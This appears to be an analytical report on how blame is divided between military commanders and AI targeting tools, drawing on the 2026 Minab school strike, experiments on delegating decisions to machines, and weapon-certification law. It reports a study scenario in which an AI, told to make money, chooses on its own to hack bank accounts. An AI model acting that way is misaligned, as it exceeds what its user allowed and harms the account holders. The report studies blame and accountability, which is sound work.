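Officials attribute this failure to "overreliance" on AI, which blames the users and leaves the software's reputation mostly intact, as Elish's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a particular person will be blamed, which has not happened in this case. Dozens of people might have stopped the strike, including the analyst who logged his remarks in the wrong place, the staff who prepared the list, the lawyers and the commanders who approved it. None of them had a role clearly comparable to that of a driver at the wheel. The military has also not released their names, so newspapers could not have focused on one of them.

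The officials who described the investigation may have had their own reasons for talking. Their account spreads the fault across old data, haste, budget cuts and software, which is convenient for almost everyone in uniform and puts much of the political blame on Hegseth. It could still be accurate, and the satellite images and Palantir's statement are consistent with it, but outsiders cannot check the claims about Maven or the staff's expectations without the Pentagon's report.

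### What has happened since

In September 2026 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

The wording suggests recklessness, which is enough for some courts but generally not for the International Criminal Court, which neither Iran nor the United States has joined. The mission judged the conduct of a state, using a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would, whereas a prosecutor would have to show what a particular officer knew. The analyst's 2019 remarks prove that somebody in the American intelligence system had noticed the change, but if the remarks were kept in a separate system, the commander who approved the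 strike could say they never reached him.

The Pentagon's investigators finished most of their work months ago, according to unnamed officials. By early March, a preliminary review had already pointed to American responsibility. In July, CNN reported a delay in the military's intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, again citing unnamed sources, reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. Officially, the investigation was still going on.

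ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that by 27 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility either, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had linked the impact to an American attack in testimony to the House in May. No news report has named anyone whom the military removed, reprimanded or charged, though private reprimands are possible, as they are after any American strike.

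Other institutions have sought accountability for the strike. Families of the victims are suing the United States for compensation in an Iranian court, which held its first hearing on 24 November. The US government is unlikely to pay, and the suit does not threaten any officer's career. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give its final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the deadline has little force while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished. In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. One of its articles ties the strike to Hegseth's cuts in civilian protection (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

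Massie's resolution blames Hegseth, at the top of the chain of command, rather than an operator. That makes sense if the decisive errors were cutting the staff and setting the pace, but blaming him does nothing to make a colonel more careful about approving a list.

### Operator, machine or nobody?

| Case | Deaths | Where investigators or officials put the fault | Known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
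| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | Classification criteria, training, identification equipment | None |
| Uber, 2018 | 1 | The test driver, then Uber's safety practices and state oversight | Probation for the driver |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | The captain and his team, training, faulty equipment | Unspecified "accountability actions" |
| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | Old intelligence, haste, staff cuts, overreliance on AI, according to unnamed officials | None |

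In most of the military cases, nobody was publicly punished. Investigators criticised the operators on the Gettysburg and the users of Maven, which fits the first half of Elish's pattern, but the known consequences were far milder than in the Uber case. Blame has not shifted to the machines instead, at least not with any consequences for a manufacturer. The software's faults were one item in a list so long that it was hard to single anyone out.

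The difference between Vasquez and the officers comes partly from who had the power to punish them and partly from how visible they were. Millions of people saw a video of Vasquez's face, while the officers who approved the Minab strike remain anonymous. War also makes people more forgiving, because an officer who is under fire, or expects to be, has an excuse that a test driver in Arizona does not.

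Either pattern would give the hypothetical colonel some comfort. If blame falls on the nearest human, that person is the duty officer, not the colonel. If blame spreads until it reaches nobody, the colonel is safe too, and he doesn't need to convince anyone that the machine was at fault, as long as the machine, the data, the contractor and the staffing each explain part of what went wrong.

Four cases are too few to estimate a colonel's odds of being punished, and any punishment over Minab could still be years away. Minab has also received more publicity than any of the earlier cases. If the Pentagon's report named an officer who had approved the school as a target without checking it, and the Army or Navy then ended his career, officers across the services who use Maven would hear about it.

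## How do people divide blame between humans and machines in experiments?

Real accidents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much a machine's involvement changed who was blamed. Experimenters can keep the harm the same and change only who or what caused it. In most of these experiments, people mainly blame whoever chose the harmful act, and they blame a human more than a machine for the same role. So a commander attracts more blame than his software would in the same role, but he may reduce his share by letting the software choose.

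Most participants were students or people paid a small sum to take an online survey, and none of them was deciding a real officer's career.

### Delegating to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether someone can escape punishment by handing an unpopular decision to another person. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for points worth about $2.40 each. One player, the dictator, could split 20 points equally, or give himself and a deputy nine each and the other two players one each. He could also leave the choice to the deputy, who gained just as much from the unequal split. One of the other two players could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

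This version had 144 participants, half of whom decided on punishments. When the dictator chose the unequal split himself, these players took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated the decision and the deputy chose the unequal split, they took an average of 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the deputy. If the deputy chose the equal split, the dictator lost almost nothing.

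The dictators seem to have expected this. In a version without punishment, 17 percent delegated, compared with 56 percent when the others could punish them. Each version had only about 35 dictators, so the percentages are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Delegating was also the most profitable choice on average. In a version with ten rounds, delegating continued to reduce the punishment dictators received, and they delegated more often in the later rounds.

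In another version, with 132 students, the dictator could hand the choice to a computerised die with a 40 percent chance of picking the unequal split. He lost 2.98 points if the die picked it, compared with 4.64 if he chose it himself. The die took some of the blame off him, but much less than a deputy did. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold someone responsible for making the bad outcome more likely, and don't hold chance responsible. If so, a targeting tool would protect a colonel from blame much better if people saw it as a deputy than if they saw it as a die.

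Having someone else announce a decision can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair split. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. A colonel who approved a strike and then sent his duty officer to explain it might expose both of them to more punishment.

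### Delegating to a machine

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, asked whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a computer. Their 2018 working paper describes the game. If two deciders both chose the selfish option, they earned 6 units each and a third person earned 1. If either refused, all three earned 5. Some deciders had a human partner, while others had a computer that chose the selfish option as often as earlier human players had. The deciders rated their own responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100.

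The type of partner had no detectable effect on these ratings and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on choices. A conference version of the study, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, so the later null result may not be very reliable. Each decider could block the selfish outcome alone, which may be why the type of partner made little difference.

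Observers' judgements matter more for an officer's career than his own sense of guilt. In an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2016), which the working paper summarises, people could delegate a decision affecting a third party to another person or to an algorithm that behaved just as people had. About 27 percent chose the algorithm. Impartial observers rewarded participants more for delegating to a person than to the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

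Six years later, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* that decision makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. Both findings could be right, because observers might dislike the choice of a machine but still blame the person less once the machine has done harm. In that case, a colonel would face the least blame if his headquarters chose the machine for him.

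Delegation can also change how people behave before anyone judges them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, mostly using a task in which people earned more by misreporting die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent asked for full honesty. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Köbis says people are more willing to act unethically through machines, "especially when they don't have to say it outright".

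Cheating for small sums is very different from killing. But a colonel who would never order a strike on a house he doubted was a valid target might still lower the score at which his tool recommends a strike, because he would not have to choose a specific house.

### Drone strikes and shared driving

*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys in which respondents read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Only 51 percent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the drone and 72 percent about the AI, and the main comparisons excluded those who were not. More than 80 percent of those included thought the strike should go ahead, whether the pilot, the drone or the AI was deciding.

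Respondents blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was smaller or absent for the machines. Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command. A pilot who launches can point to superiors who wanted the strike, while one who cancels seems to have gone against them. Respondents were less ready to see the machines this way, so they did not give the machines the same excuse for launching.

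If senior officers reason in the same way, a commander who follows an approved plan to strike is safer from blame than one who stops it, whether or not a machine was involved. However, the pilot in the survey knew about both the threat and the child. The colonel may not know that there is a family in the house, and respondents might blame someone less if he held back because he was unsure.

More recent experiments on blame for military AI are hard to find, and the most detailed work from 2026 is set in banks and civil disputes.

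Shared driving more closely resembles a person supervising a machine. Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), described cars with a primary driver and a secondary driver who could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and each car killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The conviction of the Uber test driver in Arizona fits this result.

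By contrast, Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). This need not contradict Awad's result, because people may judge a machine more harshly when it drives alone than when there is also a human to blame.

People can also assign some responsibility to something they regard as equipment. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they strongly perceived the assistants as tools. More active assistants received more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones.

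### The bank employee with an AI colleague

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people assign more responsibility to a human whose teammate is an AI rather than another person. Across four online studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that made a mistake when processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. One member was an employee, and the other was either a second employee or an AI system. The story did not reveal which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a slider, where 100 meant that the human they were judging was fully responsible.

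| Study | Participants | Person judged | Responsibility with an AI partner | Responsibility with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Another employee | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | As above | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, own role | 601 across both versions | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
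| 4, someone else's role | As above | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human received between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI. (The paper gives two slightly different means for one condition in Study 2.) The increase ranged from 0.24 standard deviations, which is small, to 0.71, which is fairly large. People even assigned more responsibility to themselves, although they would have faced no penalty for blaming the AI.

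Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis beforehand. This matters most for Study 1, where the result only just reached statistical significance. The other comparisons were much clearer and pointed the same way, so the effect is probably real for this kind of story. But all four studies used similar stories about loans, so we cannot conclude from them whether the effect would appear after an airstrike.

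The AI still received some of the responsibility, between about 34 and 52 points, and in Study 1 participants gave it slightly more than they gave themselves. Participants also disagreed with one another more when the partner was an AI. In the serious version of Study 2, their answers were about twice as spread out with an AI partner as with a human one, where most people stayed near an even split. If only a few superiors judged an officer, his share of the blame would therefore depend a good deal on who they were.

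The proposed explanation is perceived autonomy, or how free people think each team member was to act differently. In Study 2, participants saw the human as much freer than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point average effect. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have justified blaming the employee by describing her as free.

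Nyilasy and colleagues tested two other explanations. Participants with an AI partner did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

Their view that participants had no good reason to depart from an even split seems too strong. Most people would assume that a bank employee can check an AI's work and that the AI cannot overrule her. Participants who assumed this had reason to think she could have prevented the mistake.

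### Who decided to rob the bank?

In the five online studies reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants exactly what a person and an AI system had each done in a story about hacking bank accounts. In the basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one more without blaming the other less.

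In the first study, 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The next two studies, with about 160 participants each, changed who chose the crime and who carried it out.

| Who decided to hack | Who did the hacking | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human, who ordered the AI to do it | The AI | 87 | 47 |
| The AI, after the human told it to make money | The AI | 50 | 74 |
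| The AI, which also set its own goal | The AI | 49 | 73 |
| The AI, which ordered the human to do it | The human | 87 | 57 |
| The human, after the AI told him to make money | The human | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI whenever the two played the same part. A human who decided on the crime but left the hacking to the AI received 87 points of blame, while an AI that decided on the crime but left the hacking to the human received 57. A human who hacked on the AI's orders received 87, while an AI that hacked on the human's orders received 47. The human received about twice as much blame as the AI even for the harmless instruction to make money.

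But the human user also received 37 points less blame when he left the method to the AI than when he ordered the hacking. For the colonel, ordering a strike on a particular house resembles ordering the hacking, and telling a system to find and destroy enemy fighters resembles telling it to make money. If people judged the colonel the same way, he would have a strong motive to give the system a broad goal and let it pick the houses.

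The comparison is imperfect because the user who only wanted money had not asked for anything wrong, so the versions differed in the user's intentions as well as the AI's freedom. When the AI set its own goal, it had even more freedom, but the blame hardly changed. This suggests that the user's innocence mattered at least as much as the AI's autonomy. A colonel who connects a list to armed munitions knows that they will kill people, so he could expect a smaller reduction in blame.

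The last two studies added more parties to the story. In one, the company that developed the AI had skipped its security tests, and the user left the system running unsupervised. Participants rated the user as significantly less responsible for causing the harm than in the earlier study, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the other study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The blame participants assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28 points, although he had done the same thing.

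The users who received less blame had told the AI only to make money. When the user ordered the hacking himself, splitting the AI into components did not significantly reduce his blame. The comparisons are also between groups recruited for different studies, so differences between the participants could explain some of the result. Still, an officer awaiting an investigation might receive less blame if he described his targeting system as many separate parts.

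### Where blame goes when a machine cannot be at fault

A board or court cannot punish software, so it must decide what to do with any blame it would have given the machine. Nguyen and colleagues studied this problem in a preregistered experiment with 199 American participants, who acted as jurors in civil cases. Each participant judged two of four stories. In one, an editor gave an unpublished manuscript to an AI system that later revealed its contents. In another, an AI system deleted business data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

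About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story, while most blamed only the people and companies involved. Participants faulted the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm. One put 65 percent of the fault on a system that had deleted data, because it had not asked anyone first.

Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked all participants to divide the fault again without the AI. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 percent), participants moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim rather than all of it to the company. That portion went only to the user in 31 judgements, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

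Part of this shift is arithmetic. A participant might give 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the AI is removed and the other shares keep the same proportions, the user's share rises to 41 percent even though the participant has not changed her mind about him. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found extra blame moving to the user or victim in only 27 percent of cases. This adjusted figure is better evidence that people look for someone near the harm to blame, as in a moral crumple zone.

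In a wrongful strike, the colonel or his duty officer would be the user, and the armed service that supplied the tool would be roughly in the company's position. The experiment suggests that if people couldn't blame the machine, they would shift some of its blame to the service and some to the officers, but it doesn't show how much each would get. The victims in the stories had also been careless, unlike a family asleep at home, so in a strike there would be fewer parties to blame.

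### Why the results conflict

The results of the two 2026 experiments on bank harms seem to conflict. Nyilasy and colleagues found that having an AI partner increases the responsibility people assign to the human, while in Carro and Lagnado's basic story people blamed the AI much more than its user. The main difference is that Carro and Lagnado told participants the AI had chosen to commit the crime. In Nyilasy and colleagues' loan studies, nobody could tell who had made the mistake, so participants probably assumed that the human was in charge.

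Nyilasy and colleagues compared the responsibility assigned to a human working with an AI and to a human working with another human, whereas Carro and Lagnado mostly compared the human's responsibility with the AI's. A person can be held more responsible with an AI partner than with a human one and still be held less responsible than the AI, as happened in the first loan study.

Carrying out the act also affects blame, but mainly for humans. People blamed a human who hacked on an AI's orders almost as much as one who hacked on his own initiative. They blamed an AI that followed human orders far less, probably because a person can refuse an order, while people assume a machine will obey.

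The ability to override the machine probably increases the human's blame for a similar reason. In the driving study, a human in the secondary role could have stepped in. In the Zurich game, the dictator gave up all control once he delegated, and he escaped about two-thirds of the punishment. But none of these experiments varied only the ability to override. Nyilasy and colleagues list it among the features future studies should vary.

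A useful experiment would compare how much people blame a duty officer who had ten minutes to reject a target with how much they blame one who had ten seconds, when the strike kills a family in both cases. If people blamed both officers equally, a commander could not count on them to notice that his control over the machine was mostly nominal.

Judgements also depend on who makes them, whom they are about and the setting. In the fourth loan study, participants assigned about 8 to 10 points less responsibility to themselves than to someone else in the same position. In the Zurich game, the punishers had lost money themselves, which may have made them harsher. Carro and Lagnado's review includes studies in which people blamed machines more than humans for driving accidents, less in a farming case and about equally in healthcare.

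### Would a promotion board judge the same way?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how promotion boards, military investigators or military judges divide blame between an officer and an AI system. The closest evidence comes from civilians, and there are several reasons to doubt that officers would judge the same way.

Officers learn early that a commander cannot delegate responsibility. A board of colonels and generals might therefore blame a delegating commander more than the students in Zurich did. But senior officers don't always follow this rule. After the World Central Kitchen strikes, the brigade commander kept his post while two of his officers lost theirs, much as the deputies in Zurich took most of the punishment.

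Promotion boards usually review an officer's record after an investigator and a superior have decided how much of the blame is his. The record may include a reprimand or a lost command, but probably not a description of how a targeting tool worked. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the earlier decisions than to the board's. A board mainly compares the officer with other candidates, and when many colonels compete for each general's post, even a little doubt could rule him out.

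An investigator can learn much more than an online participant, because he can interview the duty officer, read the software's logs and find out whether anyone had time to reject the target. Participants assigned the bank employee extra responsibility because they didn't know who had caused the error, so this effect might shrink after a good investigation. With an opaque system, some uncertainty would remain, because even the logs may not show why a house scored 97.

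A military judge decides whether one accused person committed a particular offence, rather than dividing 100 points of blame among everyone involved. Two officers can both be guilty of dereliction, and one's guilt does not reduce the other's. The mock-juror experiment comes closest to the judge's task because participants were told that the machine could not be at fault, but it concerned compensation, not criminal guilt.

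Legal training does not remove ordinary biases. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). The judges were susceptible to all five errors tested, including hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was predictable. They resisted two of the errors better than other people had, so judges do not necessarily think like online participants.

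People can also hold someone more responsible without punishing him more. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw selfish decision makers as more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them differently. The content of the advice did affect punishment. A general could likewise consider a colonel more responsible because he relied on software rather than a human adviser, and still give him the same reprimand.

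The mock jurors' explanations are another reason for caution. In the last part of that experiment, some participants learned that a small change in the percentages could cross a threshold that decided whether the victim was paid. Only 10 of their 258 judgements crossed it. The participants who crossed it and gave reasons cited facts about the case or said they wanted a higher penalty, and none mentioned the threshold. A board's written reasons might similarly leave out what its members thought would happen to an officer's career.

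The largest difference between the experiments and an army may be what the people assigning blame have at stake. The punishers in Zurich were the victims, and the online participants had no connection to the people in the stories. In an army, the general who decides whether to punish the colonel may have ordered him to use the tool. If the general blames the colonel for relying on it, people may ask why he gave the order, and if he blames the tool, they may ask why he trusted it. He might therefore prefer an explanation in which nobody did anything seriously wrong.

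## Do certification and legal review protect a commander?

Certification and legal review help a commander if the weapon turns out to be defective, but much less if he used it in the wrong place or failed to check the target. A general who would rather not find serious wrongdoing can often point out that lawyers reviewed the weapon, engineers tested it and senior officials approved it. If those approvals excused the commander who used it, he would have a reason to prefer approved machines to his own staff, whose judgement nobody has certified.

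### What the reviewers approve

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target. They assume troops will use it in the normal way. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974.

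Such a review could reject a missile that can't tell a tank from a bus, but it can't establish whether a bus will be passing the tank when the missile arrives. International humanitarian law leaves that judgment to the people who plan or decide on the attack. They must attack only military targets (distinction), hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive (proportionality), and do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce the harm (precautions).

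These questions are easy to separate for a rifle, which doesn't choose whom it hits. An autonomous weapon does part of the work of distinction itself, so its reviewers have to assess how well it recognises targets, and a weapon that does this well in a desert may do it badly in a city.

The Pentagon also requires a policy review for autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets have changed too much for the earlier approval to cover it. The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version. According to Breaking Defense,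 it added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

Many systems never go through this review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, such as the Phalanx gun on the Stark. It also does not cover software that isn't part of a weapon. The colonel could therefore let his duty officer approve the tool's list on sight without any of the senior officials having considered the arrangement. If he connected the list to loitering munitions, he would turn them into an autonomous weapon, which needs its own approval. An earlier approval of the munitions alone would not protect him. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would probably bring tools like his under review.

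The directive also calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can explain and audit, to a degree that matches the possible consequences. Those personnel could be engineers far from the colonel's headquarters, so a system could meet this requirement and still be opaque to him. The directive does not require a person to approve or supervise every attack, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) points out. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets up a process for senior leaders to accept or reject new uses of autonomy. Yet a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as having always kept a human operator in the loop. A colonel who believed this might think the approval guaranteed a human check, when his own unit was supposed to carry it out.

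| Approval | What it settles | What it leaves to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | Whether troops can use the weapon lawfully at all | Whether a particular attack is lawful |
| Directive 3000.09 review | Whether the Pentagon accepts this use of autonomy | Whether today's mission fits the approved use |
| Testing | How often the weapon fails in the conditions tested | Whether today's conditions are similar |
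| Safety certification | Whether troops can store, carry and fire it safely | Whether people near the target are safe |
| Rules of engagement | When superiors permit force | Whether the facts meet those conditions |

Safety certification mainly protects the weapon's users, for instance from a warhead that explodes in its launcher. Breaking the rules of engagement can be an offence, and an attack that follows them can still be unlawful. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine also holds commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

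### Defences after a mistaken strike

The colonel's best defence would usually be a mistake of fact. At an American court-martial, an honest mistake, even a foolish one, is enough if the offence requires knowledge or a specific intent. For most other offences, the mistake must also be reasonable. Good test results would help him because they are evidence that he had reason to expect the weapon to hit its intended target. At the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses him only if it shows that he lacked the required state of mind. Even an unreasonable mistake could therefore defeat a charge of intentionally attacking civilians.

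Courts also judge a commander on the information he had at the time. This is called the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He had his troops burn houses across Finnmark and remove the population because he thought Soviet forces were close behind. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight. They acquitted him of the charge relating to it because he could honestly have thought it necessary, but convicted him of other crimes.

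The modern version is stricter because it requires a commander to have made reasonable use of the information he had, as well as to have acted honestly. In the *Galić* case, the Yugoslav tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. For the colonel, that information would normally include the weapon's test report. If the report shows that the weapon misidentifies water trucks as rocket launchers, not having read it gives him little protection.

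Legal advice protects the colonel less than he might expect. According to the commentary in the US Manual for Courts-Martial, relying on a lawyer's advice that an act is legal is not in itself a defence. The commentary allows a narrow exception for someone who relies on a decision by an official or agency with authority over the matter, such as a person who claims benefits after the responsible official tells him he is entitled to them. The colonel could argue that a weapon's approval is a similar decision, but the officials who approved the weapon did not approve his attack.

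Legal advice is still useful evidence that a commander took care. A colonel who gives a military lawyer all the facts and follows her advice is hard to portray as careless. If he tells her only that the house scored 97, her opinion adds little to the score. Her opinion is also weaker evidence if she is afraid to object, as some lawyers may be since Hegseth removed the top lawyers of two services.

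The colonel's superiors don't have to accept any of these defences when they decide about his career, but a general may be more lenient if his own headquarters issued the weapon and vouched for it.

Overcash, in *Who's to Blame*, would hold a commander legally responsible even for harm caused by faulty programming, because commanders must reasonably understand an autonomous weapon before deploying it. That seems too strict when the fault was hidden and the test engineers also missed it. A detailed certificate would help a commander gain the understanding Overcash requires.

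### The manufacturer's stronger defence

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed off the Virginia coast. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court voted five to four to set out a defence for military contractors and sent the case back to the lower court.

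That ruling protects a contractor from state-law liability for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The majority reasoned that the government makes design choices for military reasons, and that juries should not second-guess those choices by making the contractor pay.

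Government approval can thus defeat a lawsuit against the manufacturer, but for the officer it is only one piece of evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the manufacturer faces a claim for money, while the officer faces a criminal charge or the end of his career. *Boyle* does not transfer the manufacturer's liability to the officer, and American law largely shields him from personal lawsuits over his official acts.

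A court may reject strike victims' claims without considering *Boyle*. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system on the Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because the deaths arose from combat.

It is uncertain how well *Boyle* fits software that learns from data. The government might specify how accurate a targeting tool must be without approving the numerical weights that produce its scores. A plaintiff could then argue that the government never approved a precise design.

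The duty to warn matters more to the colonel. A contractor that wants to keep its protection has good reason to tell the Pentagon about every serious weakness it knows of. If the warning reaches the colonel, he can no longer claim he didn't know about the problem. But the contractor is protected even if the warning stays in a procurement office, and then the colonel goes on using the weapon without knowing what is wrong with it.

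### A clinic inside and outside the tested conditions

Suppose the Pentagon has certified an autonomous munition that searches an area for truck-mounted rocket launchers. In tests over open farmland, it recognised 99 of every 100 launchers and mistook one civilian truck in 1,000 for a launcher. A colonel sends it over similar farmland. His staff have checked the no-strike list and recent drone video and found no medical site, but a charity opened a clinic in a farmhouse there the night before. The munition mistakes a truck unloading oxygen cylinders at the clinic door for a launcher, and the strike hits the clinic.

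A court would probably not convict the colonel of anything. The tests gave him good reason to think that the munition would find launchers, and his staff's checks gave him good reason to think that no clinic was there. His superiors could still relieve him, and they might feel pressure to do so if the charity were well known.

The commander would be in more trouble if the charity had sent him the clinic's coordinates and his staff had failed to record them. That would be a failure to take precautions, and the munition's certification could not excuse it, because the testers knew nothing about the clinic.

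A month later the colonel uses the same munition in a city. The test figures could now mislead him even if the munition recognised trucks as well as before. Suppose the farmland held 10 launchers and 90 civilian trucks. If the munitions examined every vehicle, they would pick out about 9.9 launchers and 0.09 civilian trucks on average, so fewer than one attack in 100 would be a mistake. If the city holds 10 launchers and 20,000 civilian trucks, the munitions would again pick out about 9.9 launchers, but also about 20 civilian trucks. About two attacks in three would be mistakes, even though both error rates on the certificate were still correct.

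CNAS notes that AI performs poorly in unexpected conditions, so the error rates would probably rise as well. If a munition then hits a clinic in the city, the certificate becomes evidence against the colonel because it records that the tests took place over farmland. He can't easily claim that nobody told him about the limits. Since 2012 the directive has also required the heads of combatant commands to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and certification.

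An American prosecutor could charge a commander who went beyond a certificate with dereliction of duty and, if people died, perhaps with involuntary manslaughter. But going beyond a certificate is not itself a war crime, and the case would be weaker at the International Criminal Court, where recklessness is not enough for direct liability.

The colonel might be able to defend his decision. If his engineers had flown the munition over the city for a week with its warhead disabled, and it had chosen targets accurately, that would have replaced much of the missing test. If the launchers were killing people every hour, he might argue that he had no time to test it. An order from his division to use the munition in the city would also help him, unless he knew the order was unlawful or any sensible person would have known.

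The colonel may not notice when he is using the munition outside the conditions it was tested in. The enemy might start parking launchers among ambulances, or a software update might change what the munition recognises. Under the directive, the services and the Pentagon's testing offices must watch for changes that require new tests. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. If nobody monitors the munition or warns the colonel, he is more likely to make a mistake, and it is easier to excuse.

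### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

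The presidential memorandum calls for AI systems that are "robust", which it defines as maintaining a level of performance even outside their intended operating conditions. If an updated directive made developers measure this, the colonel might learn how his munition behaves in a city before he sends it there. But the memorandum's main aim is faster adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The memorandum's section on accountability keeps commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but not for mistaken strikes.

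A separate memo from Hegseth, dated 28 September and reissued with corrections on 5 November, speeds up approvals for weapons and other equipment that stop drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The correction removed references to a particular deputy general counsel, and completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

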